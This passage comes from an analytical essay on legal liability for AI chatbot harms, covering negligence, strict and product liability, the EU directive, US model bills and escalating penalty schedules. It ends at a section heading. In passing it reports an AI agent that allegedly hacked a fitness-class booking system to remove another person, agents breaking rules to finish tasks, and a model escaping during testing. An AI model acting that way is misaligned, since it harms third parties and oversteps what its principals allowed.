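The two rules are no longer equivalent when most victims receive no compensation. If the probability of proof is 2%, a developer that spends nothing on safety expects to pay 2% of $30, or 60 cents, per user. Under either rule, it will not spend $5 to avoid paying 60 cents.

Suppose that courts award ten times the harm, which is about as far as the single-digit ratio for punitive damages allows. The developer then expects to pay a fifth of the harm:

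| | Cost per user if it spends nothing | Cost per user if it spends $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $6 | $5 + $3 = $8 |
| Negligence | $6 | $5 |

The developer spends the $5 on care under negligence, where doing so removes its expected damages, but not under strict liability, where it only halves them. Strict liability with awards that are too small can therefore produce less care than negligence. Its advantage over negligence appears only with the full multiplier or a much higher chance of proof.

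Negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell whether a developer was careful. If they cannot distinguish well-chosen testing from paperwork, the developer will buy whichever is cheaper.

### Defective products

American courts apply strict product liability only when the product was defective. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how this rule developed. In the 19th century, an injured person could usually sue only the seller with whom they had a contract. Then *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) let a driver sue the car's manufacturer for negligence. In 1965, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, endorsed strict liability for products more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

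Most cases at the time concerned single faulty items, like a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. Later plaintiffs brought different complaints, and courts now sort them into three kinds:

| Defect | What is wrong | What most courts look at |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This item departs from the maker's own design | Only whether it departs |
| Design | The design itself is dangerous, so every item is | Whether the risks outweigh the benefits |
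| Warning | The maker did not mention a risk that users could not easily see | Whether the maker acted reasonably |

A claimant would much prefer to call a chatbot's bad reply a manufacturing defect. The analogy has some merit, because a model that answers a question dangerously once in 10,000 times is somewhat like a factory that turns out one cracked bottle in 10,000. The developer would argue that nothing departed from the design, because it chose a system that picks its words partly at random, and every copy works the same way. If courts accept that argument, the claimant has to bring a design claim.

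For design claims, most courts use some form of the risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the design's useful features against its dangers. The 1998 *Restatement (Third)* went further and required the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design, but few courts have adopted a rule that demanding.

Suppose a family sues the developer that spends $5 per user because their son was among the three people per million it injured. Their lawyer proposes the $15 version as the alternative. It would have prevented one injury per million, worth $5 per user, at an extra cost of $10 per user. A jury that follows the test should find that the $5 version was not defective, and the family gets nothing. As under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $15 of harm per user. Sharkey calls the test "negligence-inflected". Unlike in a negligence case, the jury judges the product and not the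 maker's efforts, so a developer cannot excuse a bad design by showing how hard it tried. But a firm that chose the right design has no more reason to limit its scale than it had under negligence.

It is also unclear whether a chatbot is a product. Courts have traditionally held providers of professional services, such as doctors and architects, only to a negligence standard, and they have hesitated to treat intangible things as products. A chatbot that recommends a dose does a doctor's work, but for millions of patients. Sharkey would allow product liability claims over anything that exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which would include AI because of its scale.

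Her larger argument is that liability produces information about risks. Drug makers must keep monitoring their products after approval, and lawsuits uncover side effects that the regulator has missed. She expects product claims to make AI developers monitor their systems in the same way. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, instead expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If a developer never runs a study, there are no results to use against it in court. Much depends on how courts treat developers that did not investigate. A rule covering risks that the developer "should have known" about reduces the legal advantage of not investigating, but some advantage remains when the harm is so rare that an investigation could plausibly have found nothing.

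### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles some of these points for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their private property and loss of their data. They must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

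For chatbot victims, the rules on evidence matter most. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must also presume certain facts unless the manufacturer disproves them:

- They presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
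- They presume causation if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it.
- They presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats such presumptions as part of a wider shift towards stricter liability, because they move some of the burden of proof to developers.

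The effect of these presumptions on incentives is hard to predict. In the running example, 1,300 users suffer the injury and the system caused 300 of the cases. A developer could try to rebut the presumption of causation by showing a 77% chance that each claimant would have been injured anyway. If that rebuttal always worked, the firm would pay nothing. If it never worked and all 1,300 users sued, the firm would pay $6.5 billion for $1.5 billion of harm. But if it never worked and only 300 sued, the firm would pay the correct total, even if the system hadn't caused those claimants' injuries. A generous presumption can therefore act as a crude damages multiplier, which is useful because the directive itself provides only for compensation.

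Two limits could matter a good deal for chatbots. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. And in 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, ruling against a reader who had followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose falls somewhere between that newspaper and a faulty program.

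Manufacturers also escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence seems to suit a failure that would take hundreds of millions of conversations to find, but it is weaker for a chatbot than for an ordinary appliance, because the relevant period includes the time when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A chatbot runs on its developer's servers throughout, so the developer keeps collecting logs that could reveal the defect.

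The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue under national fault rules, partly by presuming that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Companies cannot claim under the product directive, and neither can people who lose only money, so these victims depend on ordinary national law. The product directive may also not cover a model that escapes during testing, since its developer has not yet put it on the market. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving agents, including some during testing, have intensified the debate. Jahangir also discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours a renewed European approach.

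### Adding up scattered deaths

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills for American state legislatures. The more radical one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), drops the question of defect. It declares the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. Harm is catastrophic if it reaches any of four thresholds:

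- 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness in 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives dramatic examples such as a bioweapon, but the bill also counts deaths and injuries from the "cumulative operation" of a developer's models over any twelve months. A hundred unconnected deaths in a hundred towns would qualify, even if several models had caused them, so a developer could not restart the count by releasing a new version.

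That brings rare probabilistic harms within a law written for disasters, though rather unevenly. If the 300 extra injuries in the running example were all deaths, the developer would owe compensation for every one. If they were all serious but not fatal, it would owe nothing under this bill, because 300 is below 500. Near the threshold the incentive becomes extreme:

99 deaths: $0

100 deaths: 100 × $5 million = $500 million

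Under this bill, the hundredth death costs the developer $500 million and the next one $5 million. The bill gives a developer that expects 20 deaths a year no reason to reduce that number to 10.

A fixed threshold of 100 deaths also does not vary with the number of users. A service with 1.2 billion users reaches it at a rate of one death for every 12 million users. A service with two million users and a rate a hundred times higher would cause about 17 deaths and not be covered by the bill. This may be deliberate, since the bill covers only developers that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing, provisionally set at 10²⁶ operations. Independent companies that build products on another developer's model are exempt but remain liable under other laws.

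The bill does not relax the proof of causation, which creates a problem for the first family to sue. To show that their daughter's death was part of a catastrophic harm, they would have to show that the developer's models caused at least 99 other deaths. Group statistics might be enough for this, because comparing users with similar non-users can reveal 300 extra deaths without identifying which deaths were extra. But the same statistics would give only a 23% probability that the models caused their daughter's death. The family could meet the threshold and still lose, unless her transcript was unusually clear.

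State attorneys general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, except where the harm involved critical infrastructure. If a hundred deaths in a year counted as one violation, the penalty would be at most $50,000 per death.

The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), covers harms below the thresholds. It treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and it sets no minimum number of victims. But it also brings fault back, because a court deciding whether a model is defective must consider whether the developer's testing was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", along with its safety protocols and the means it gave people to intervene. A developer that had done well on all of these would have a good defense against a family whose son was one of three in a million. The bill's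 rules on evidence are stronger. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years, and if they could not produce them, the court could presume that the facts those records concerned were unfavorable to the developer. This rule would make deleting transcripts much less useful to a developer trying to lower its chance of paying.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

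Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican in Congress, are working on a bill called the SAFE AI Act. They published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Most of the draft concerns duties rather than injuries. The outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by Jacobs's office, included safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for violations, and left states free to adopt stronger protections.

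Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. They call the regime ambitious and note that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a separate draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties.

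Third parties are normally people outside the dealings between a developer and its customer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a minor Australian case in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That person had not chosen the agent and could not have avoided the harm. Shavell's distinction between strangers and customers gives a reason to start strict liability with third parties. But that would leave out users who follow a chatbot's bad medical advice, and users are the victims in nearly all the chatbot lawsuits so far.

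"Unintended" will also need a definition. No developer intends its chatbot to encourage suicide, but a developer could argue that an agent that broke a rule to finish its task was doing what the customer asked for.

### The case against one strict rule

Some scholars would apply strict liability only to certain kinds of AI harm. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues for enterprise liability, under which manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their systems, whether or not anyone was at fault. He sets three conditions. The enterprise must be able to reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, and liability must lead it to do so. Consumers must be unable to respond to injury costs, partly because their health insurers charge them the same premium whether or not they use risky AI. The remaining injuries must be independent of each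 other, so that insurers can spread the risk.

Financial advice does not meet the last condition. When a market falls, every client loses at once, and an adviser liable for the losses would be insuring against something nobody controls. Logue thinks all three conditions hold for physical harm, and he sketches a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and no lawsuits under state law for the harms it covers.

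Chatbots fit these conditions less well than self-driving cars do. Injuries from wrong doses are physical, and the developer is probably best placed to prevent them. With suicide, it is harder to say who was best placed to prevent the death. Chatbot injuries are also not always independent, because one faulty update reaches every user on the same day. Fixed benefits would also rule out a multiplier, so the scheme would depend on most injured people claiming, which is a reasonable hope if claiming is easy.

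Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI or different harms, even though American injury law has tended towards uniform rules in the long run. They also think the opacity of AI systems is less of an obstacle than many lawyers fear, because a court can judge what a system did without knowing why it did it. Their approach is harder to apply to systems with many uses. The same chatbot can help with a contract, a rash and a short story, and a developer that cannot predict which rule will apply cannot easily take it into account when deciding how much to spend on safety.

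Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Judges reserve the rule for a few abnormally dangerous activities, and when deciding whether an activity qualifies, they consider how common it is and how much the community values it. More than a billion people use AI, so it is a poor candidate. That is presumably why the Future of Life Institute wants legislatures to declare AI abnormally dangerous.

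Calo expects that plaintiffs will have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while nobody has settled what reasonable safety practice is. He still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

Courts could keep the negligence standard but make negligence easier to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for models, under which a plaintiff should reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something close to an intentional crime or clearly falls short of the safe performance that people can legitimately expect. This might help a family whose transcript shows a chatbot urging their son to kill himself, but it would help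 less when someone received bad advice that sounded sensible.

### Few victims sue

All these rules depend on somebody bringing a claim. Suppose a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller and a user spends two days in hospital, at a cost of $20,000. Proving the case would require experts on the model and on the medicine, and access to the developer's records. That would cost perhaps $200,000, so no sensible lawyer would take the case. If 1,000 users had the same complaint and shared the evidence, the cost would fall to $200 each.

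An American class action allows this. A few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the result binds all who do not opt out. In the running example the difference would be enormous:

Individual lawsuits at a 2% chance of payment: 300 × 2% × $5 million = $30 million

A class action that recovers the full harm: 300 × $5 million = $1.5 billion

The class action does the work of a multiplier of 50, without any punitive damages and without paying one victim for another's injury.

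But a judge must first certify the class. The members' claims must raise common questions, and in most suits for money those questions must outweigh the individual ones. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to certify a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions separately. AI makes certification easier in one respect, because when a single model replaces those managers, everyone has dealt with the same system and a court can examine its design and testing once. If a faulty update switches off crisis referrals for a month, every affected user can raise the same question about it.

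AI makes it harder in one respect to combine many people's claims into one lawsuit, because a chatbot writes a different reply for each person, while a misleading web page is the same for everyone who reads it. One user might have mentioned an ulcer when another didn't, or one might have followed the advice when another asked a pharmacist. Each person also has to show that the advice caused their injury, and a judge may well decide that the claims are too different to be tried together.

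Lawmakers affect how easily a class can be certified when they choose what a claimant must prove. If the wrong is the developer's decision to release an inadequately tested model, the main evidence is the same for every class member. Certification would be easier still if the law entitled users of such a model to a fixed payment without proof that it had injured them. But the developer would then be paying for its conduct and not for harm, and might owe the same sum after a year without injuries as after a year with 300.

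Courts could also make proportional awards through class actions, because statistics can show how many injuries a system caused in a group even when no member can prove their own case. The developer would pay the total damages into one fund for the class. But American judges have often been reluctant to rely on statistics this way.

Some users will be unable to take their claims to court, because companies can write terms of service that send disputes to private arbitration individually. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), federal law has overridden state rules that forbid such clauses in consumer contracts. Both of the institute's bills would void these clauses, but if a state enacted either bill, courts would probably strike down that part. Congress could pass the same ban without this difficulty. The person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class never accepted the developer's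 terms, so such a clause would not block a claim.

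## Raising the penalty for repeat offenders

Under a fixed charge, a developer pays as much for its hundredth bad reply as for its first, and under strict liability it pays as much for the tenth death as for the ninth. Most people would expect the law to punish the tenth more severely, and American statutes usually do. Dana lists maximum penalties for repeat violations that double under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, triple under the law on hazardous waste sites, and rise to as much as ten times the base penalty under workplace safety law.

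Economists have trouble explaining why repeat offenders should face higher penalties. If the penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of proof, the firm's expected penalty equals the harm every time, so its record should not matter. Waste dumped in the ocean does the same damage whether or not the company has dumped waste before. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, notes that on this theory a repeat crime is no different from a repeat purchase, and shops do not charge regular customers more. In the running example, the right penalty for a proven injury is $250 million whether it is the developer's first or its fortieth.

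An economist who wants penalties to rise therefore has to name something that changes between one violation and the next.

### Offenders who are hard to deter

One candidate is what the regulator learns about the offender's motives. In the model of Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, people gain from an offence in two ways. A speeding driver may save time, which counts as a benefit to society, and may also enjoy the thrill of endangering others, which does not. The driver compares the sum of the two with the fine, and the authorities can observe neither. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's numerical example has a harm of $7,500 and four kinds of people:

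| Acceptable gain | Illicit gain | Total gain | Should this person offend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | No |
| $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| $5,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | No |
| $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | Yes |

No single fine deters only the people who should be deterred. A fine of $22,500 fails to deter the person who gains $30,000, and a fine of $32,500 deters the person who gains $25,000, whose acceptable gain exceeds the harm. Suppose each person has two chances to offend, with the same illicit gain both times but an acceptable gain that varies. Under either uniform fine, people with the high illicit gain are more likely to offend the first time, so it makes sense to fine a second offense more. A fine of $20,000 to $25,000 for the first offense and $30,000 to $35,000 for the second produces a net benefit of $1,875 per person, compared with $1,250 for either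 uniform fine.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. In this example, a rising schedule is best only if the harm is between $6,250 and $8,750. If the acceptable gain is fixed and the thrill varies, repeat offenders are likely to have a good reason to offend, so the best fine falls with each offense. If both gains are fixed, or both vary, the fine should be the same for every offense.

An AI company presumably gets no pleasure from skipping tests, so it is also hard to say what its illicit gain would be. Dana objects that economics offers no basis for separating illicit gains from other gains, and finds the argument persuasive only for acts that nobody should ever commit, such as violent crime. Over-optimism is a more plausible trait for a developer's record to reveal. Dana mentions that a record may help to identify offenders who consistently underestimate their chance of getting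 caught, and a regulator cannot easily spot such developers in advance. Yet he also argues that the vivid experience of a recent penalty corrects this optimism, in which case the second penalty could be smaller.

Miceli drops the distinction between gains and assumes that the offence should never happen. Some offenders gain a little from it, some gain more, and the rest will offend whatever the penalty. The authorities cannot tell them apart, and punishment costs society something. Suppose an offence does harm of 100 and is worth 60 to low-gain offenders and 100 to high-gain ones. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size and each unit of punishment costs society one unit.

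The authorities could charge 200 for a first offence and nothing for a second. (The penalty has to be 200 because it must outweigh the gains from both offences.) This deters everybody who can respond to a penalty, but the authorities have to punish all the others heavily. Alternatively, they could ignore first offences and charge 100 for the second. Using Miceli's cost formulas, the two schedules compare as follows:

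| Share of people whom no penalty deters | Cost of charging 200, then 0 | Cost of charging 0, then 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | 220 |
| 40% | 160 | 180 |

The rising schedule is the better choice when most people can't be deterred, because it saves the expense of punishing them the first time. It would never be better if punishment cost society nothing, and a fine costs society almost nothing. Miceli suggests that the cost might include the public's dislike of disproportionate penalties, which could be considerable for a $250 million fine over one injury. But he admits that economic models probably miss an important reason for rising penalties, that they "feel right".

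### Records and the chance of detection

Dana thinks the puzzle is worse than other economists had realised. Regulators who have prosecuted a company know how it works, whom to question and where to look, so they are more likely to catch it next time. If a violation does $200 of harm and the chance of detection is 20% for a company with a clean record and 30% for one with a past violation, the formula gives:

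Clean record: $200 / 0.2 = $1,000

One past violation: $200 / 0.3 ≈ $667

The penalty for a repeat offender should fall if its record makes regulators more likely to detect its violations. A new case may also prompt regulators to investigate the company's past. Suppose two companies each have an old violation that nobody has noticed, and that detecting a new one would expose it with a probability of 10% for the company with a record and 1% for the other. If both face a 20% chance of detection for the new violation, the right penalties are $909 for the company with a record and $999 for the other. If the chance is 40% for the company with a record, its penalty drops to $455.

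This argument fits AI developers rather well. After a first case, a regulator might have seen the developer's logs, its test results and the names of the engineers who ran the tests. If that raised the probability of proof from 2% to 10%, the right penalty for a $5 million injury would fall from $250 million to $50 million. A court is more likely to award the smaller amount, and a developer is more likely to be able to pay it.

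But Dana also gives reasons to raise penalties for repeat offenders. A company that has already been penalized knows what to hide. The first scandal probably does the most damage to its reputation, so legal penalties might have to rise to keep the total punishment constant. Rising penalties may also teach people that the conduct is wrong, which costs less than frightening them into compliance.

Mungan (2010), in *Repeat Offenders*, turned the contest between learning offenders and learning regulators into a condition. Let *E* be the drop in the chance of detection that an offender gains from experience, *X* the further drop from having gone through a conviction, and *L* the rise because the authorities now know the offender. A rising schedule can achieve the ideal level of deterrence only if:

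E / (2 − p) + X > L

Suppose a developer with a 2% proof probability responds to its first lawsuit by deleting transcripts sooner, and *p* falls to 1%. Then *X* is one percentage point, and if regulators have learned nothing, the penalty should double to $500 million. If the first judgment instead orders the developer to keep its logs and open them to an outside monitor, *L* is probably larger than *X*, and the penalty need not rise. Whether the penalty should rise or fall may therefore depend on what the first judgment requires besides money.

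### When the first violation may be bad luck

These models treat the violation as a choice. But the careful developer in the earlier example still injures three users in a million, so its first proven injury is weak evidence of carelessness. The court may also have been wrong about the cause. Another group of models starts from the possibility of such a mistake and suits rare harms much better.

Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, considers somebody who leaves income off a tax return and says it was an oversight. The tax authority can see the omission but not the intention, and even a person who never cheats commits the offence by accident with probability *a* in each period. If the encounter happens only once, the authority must either punish honest people along with cheats or forgive everyone and invite cheating.

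When the same person files a return every year, the authority can use the record. Rubinstein's rule is to punish an offence only if the person's past frequency of offending exceeds the accident rate plus a margin, where *t* is the number of past periods and *k* is a constant above 1:

margin = √(2k × a(1 − a) × ln(ln t) / t)

With an accident rate of 5% and *k* set at 1.1, the margin is about 4 percentage points after 100 periods, so the authority punishes anyone whose accident frequency is above 9%. After 10,000 periods the margin is about half a point and the threshold is 5.5%. An honest person's frequency settles towards 5% and almost surely crosses the threshold only a finite number of times. If someone regularly cheats, their frequency crosses the threshold and the authority keeps punishing them until it falls back below.

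The margin has to shrink at the right speed. If it stayed at 2 points, a calculating taxpayer could cheat an extra 1% of the time and almost never pay the penalty. With no margin, honest people would repeatedly exceed the benchmark by chance. Rubinstein also allows for offences that the authority misses. If the authority discovers a share *d* of all offences, the benchmark becomes *a* × *d* plus a shrinking margin, where *a* is the accident rate. With a 5% accident rate and 2% discovery, *a* × *d* is one discovered offence per thousand periods.

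This rule depends on the rate of offences, so a person with forty offences may owe nothing if they are spread over a thousand tax returns. It determines whether to punish, but the size of the penalty is fixed, so it is not strictly an escalating schedule. The proof also assumes that encounters repeat forever and that people care only about their long-run average payoff. These assumptions fit a taxpayer better than a chatbot that its developer will replace within a year. The authority must also know the accident rate, and nobody knows that rate for AI injuries.

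A second event is better evidence than one alone because bad luck seldom strikes the same careful firm twice. Suppose that one firm in ten is careless, that a careless firm has a 50% chance of a finding against it in a given year, and that a careful firm has a 5% chance, through accident or a court's mistake. After one finding:

Careless: 10% × 50% = 5% of all firms

Careful: 90% × 5% = 4.5% of all firms

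The regulator should put the chance that the firm is careless at 5 / 9.5, or 53%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. After findings in two consecutive years:

Careless: 10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%

Careful: 90% × 5% × 5% = 0.225%

The chance of carelessness is now 2.5 / 2.725, or 92%. Chu, Hu and Huang (2000), in *Punishing repeat offenders more severely*, built a model on the risk of convicting innocent people, and found that a rising schedule does better than a uniform one. The same invented firms show why. A uniform fine of $1 million per finding costs a firm that is careless for two years an expected $1 million, and a careful firm $100,000. A schedule that charges nothing for the first finding and $4 million for the second gives:

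Careless: 50% × 50% × $4 million = $1 million

Careful: 5% × 5% × $4 million = $10,000

Careless firms face the same expected penalty as before, while careful firms pay a tenth as much for their bad luck.

But a firm could skip its safety work until the first finding and behave well afterwards. Because the first violation is free, such a firm expects to pay only 50% × 5% × $4 million, or $100,000, compared with $500,000 for the careless year alone under the uniform fine. This is a reason to set a moderate first penalty, though any discount leaves some temptation to be careless at first.

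Wealth limits add another reason for a discount on the first offence. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons 2007) models agents who have limited wealth and may offend by accident even if they are law-abiding. The best sanctions fall with repeat offences if the gain from the offence is small and rise if it is large. Emons explains that rising sanctions make honesty more attractive without making crime less attractive. An offender caught twice may lose everything under either schedule, but an honest agent who has one accident pays only the first sanction, which is smaller under a rising schedule. The model reasonably describes a developer with $50 million in assets and a great deal to gain by skipping tests. Mungan points out that the result depends on making each agent choose between always offending on purpose and never doing so, which rules out a firm that is careless once and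 then reforms.

Dana has two reservations about using the risk of mistaken findings to justify escalating penalties. That risk justifies a large increase between the first violation and the second but little increase after that, since two mistaken findings are already unlikely. Many regulatory rules are also simple enough that a mistaken finding is rare even the first time.

A more serious difficulty with chatbots is that courts' mistakes may not be independent. It is very unlikely that two shoppers in a row would slip unpaid goods into the same stranger's bag. But a chatbot designed for people in mental health crises will have many users who come to harm for reasons unrelated to it, and courts that wrongly blame the chatbot for those injuries will do so repeatedly. A second finding against the developer may therefore repeat the first error and impose a larger fine.

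### New York's step and California's flat ceiling

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December. A 2026 amendment cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

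The penalties apply to large developers that fail to publish or report what the Act requires, make false statements, or break their own published safety framework. A developer's record under the Act therefore doesn't measure how many people its models have injured.

California's equivalent, SB 53, covers much the same duties, but its $1 million maximum penalty does not rise for repeat violations. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* ties the amount to the severity of the violation and does not mention earlier ones.

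The theory of accidents gives New York's threefold step little support, because a missing report is easy to verify and courts will seldom get it wrong. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, offer a better reason. A firm that is thinking of a first violation knows that a record will make any later penalty larger, so the step adds to the deterrent for the first. Suppose that a developer puts the chance of one later proven violation at 25%. The real cost of its first finding, at the maximum fines, is:

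$1 million + 25% × ($3 million − $1 million) = $1.5 million

Dana objects that the schedule also gives a discount to firms that commit their first violation late, and nothing shows that the gain outweighs that loss. The discount matters less if some other limit already keeps the first fine too low. In *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted*, Müller and Schmitz conclude that lawmakers facing such a limit should typically set the fine for a later violation above what that violation alone would justify.

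By that logic, New York's increase for repeat offenders is far too small. In the earlier example, the penalty needed for a late safety report was about $115 million. If the first fine is fixed at $1 million and there is a 25% chance of a later one, the later fine would have to be $457 million to make up the difference. New York's $3 million is a little over two days' revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the Act's threshold.

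### What counts as a repeat

The word "subsequent" needs a definition. If a developer misses three reports in one month, the maximum total penalty is $7 million if every violation after the first counts as subsequent, and $3 million if a violation counts as subsequent only when it follows a court's finding of an earlier violation.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) treats a violation as a repeat if it has already cited the employer for a substantially similar hazard, generally within the previous five years. This test works because inspectors can easily see that two missing saw guards are similar hazards. It would be harder to apply to AI, where two deaths may involve the same gap in crisis detection or two unrelated faults, and even the developer's engineers might not agree on which.

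It is also unclear when a new model counts as a new product. If each version started with a clean record, developers could clear their histories by releasing often, which most already do. But if the record never expired, a developer that had replaced a dangerous model with a safer one would still face higher penalties because of the old one. The RAISE Act already requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, and drafters could use the same test to decide when a record lapses. However, this would give developers a reason to describe every update as substantial. It is simpler to attach the record to the developer and let it fade over a fixed number of years.

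Patches raise a similar question. Suppose a developer's patch reduces the rate of suppressed crisis referrals from one conversation in 100 to one in 10,000. When another referral is missed, the user's family could reasonably see a relapse, while the engineers could reasonably still consider the patch a success. A rule that counts only incidents would treat the missed referral as a repeat offense.

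One faulty update can injure many people before anybody notices and the developer has a chance to fix it. Under the schedule that starts at $50,000 and doubles, the penalty for the twentieth injury from that update would be $26 billion. Escalation makes sense only for a violation that follows a warning and enough time to act on it, so drafters should treat all the injuries from one update as a single step on the schedule while still charging for each.

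### Why a count of incidents misleads

Even a perfect definition of a repeat would leave the problem of size. Suppose that developer A has 100 million users and injures one in a million each year, while developer B has a million users and injures 20 in a million. At a 2% proof probability, over five years:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries caused | 500 | 100 |
| Proven incidents | 10 | 2 |
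| Total under the doubling schedule | $51.15 million | $150,000 |
| Penalty per injury caused | $102,300 | $1,500 |

B is twenty times as dangerous to each user, yet A pays 68 times as much per injury. A could also split into ten companies with 10 million users each, which would reduce its total penalty to $500,000 without making any user safer. Each company would expect one proven incident in five years and pay $50,000.

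The reasoning about second incidents fails at this scale because it assumed that careful firms seldom have even one. If a careful large firm expects 5 proven incidents a year and a careless one expects 10, the chance of at least two in a year is 96% for the careful firm and 99.95% for the careless one. A regulator who initially saw a 10% chance that such a firm was careless would raise that estimate to only 10.4% after learning of a second incident.

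### A rate trigger

A rate trigger raises the penalty when measured harm per use exceeds a benchmark, whatever the total count. It is close to what Rubinstein proposed, with users in place of tax returns. The regulator first works out how many proven incidents a careful firm of the same size would have:

users × injuries per user at a careful firm × p

For a developer with 83 million users, a careful rate of three injuries per million and a proof probability of 2%, this comes to about 5 a year. The actual number will vary by chance. If incidents are independent of one another, it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare events that occur at a steady average rate. The chance of exactly *n* incidents when the expected number is *m* is:

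e^(−m) × mⁿ / n!

Suppose the trigger is 10 incidents in a year, twice the number expected from a careful firm. A careful firm would still reach it by chance in about 3% of years. A firm twice as dangerous would average 10 incidents a year, but would reach the trigger in only 54% of years. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what happens to a firm that reaches the trigger.

A smaller careful firm with 830,000 users would average 0.05 proven incidents a year, or one every twenty years. Even if the trigger were a single incident, the lowest possible, this firm would set it off in 4.9% of years and a firm of the same size but twice as dangerous in 9.5%, so the regulator would learn almost nothing about whether a firm is careful. A firm of this size would have to be 14 times as dangerous as a careful one to be caught in half of all years.

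The test improves when there are more proven incidents to count:

| Incidents a careful firm expects | Trigger | Careful firm trips it | Firm twice as dangerous trips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 15 | 23 | 3.3% | 92% |
| 25 | 35 | 3.4% | 99% |

The larger developer's expected number of proven injuries reaches 15 if the regulator adds up three years of data, though the developer may have retired the model responsible by then. It reaches 25 in a single year if the probability of proof rises from 2% to 10%. At 10%, the small firm's expected number would still be only 0.25, so a rate trigger on injuries is close to useless for small developers at any realistic level of proof. A regulator would have to rely on inspections, or on tests for bad replies, which are common enough to count.

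The trigger also assumes that every firm has the same proof probability, which is its weakest point. If a careful developer has a proof probability of 4% because it keeps full transcripts and answers families' requests, while every other firm's is 2%, it will have twice as many expected proven incidents as an equally safe competitor. The regulator would then mistake its openness for danger and activate the trigger against it in 54% of years. A burst of press coverage that led more families to come forward would have the same effect on the whole industry.

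AI incidents are also not fully independent. If each fault injured two people before the developer fixed it, a careful firm with the same average of 5 injuries a year would reach 10 in about 11% of years instead of 3%. The regulator could correct for this by grouping the injuries from each update, if it could tell which ones belonged together.

### Medicare's worst quarter

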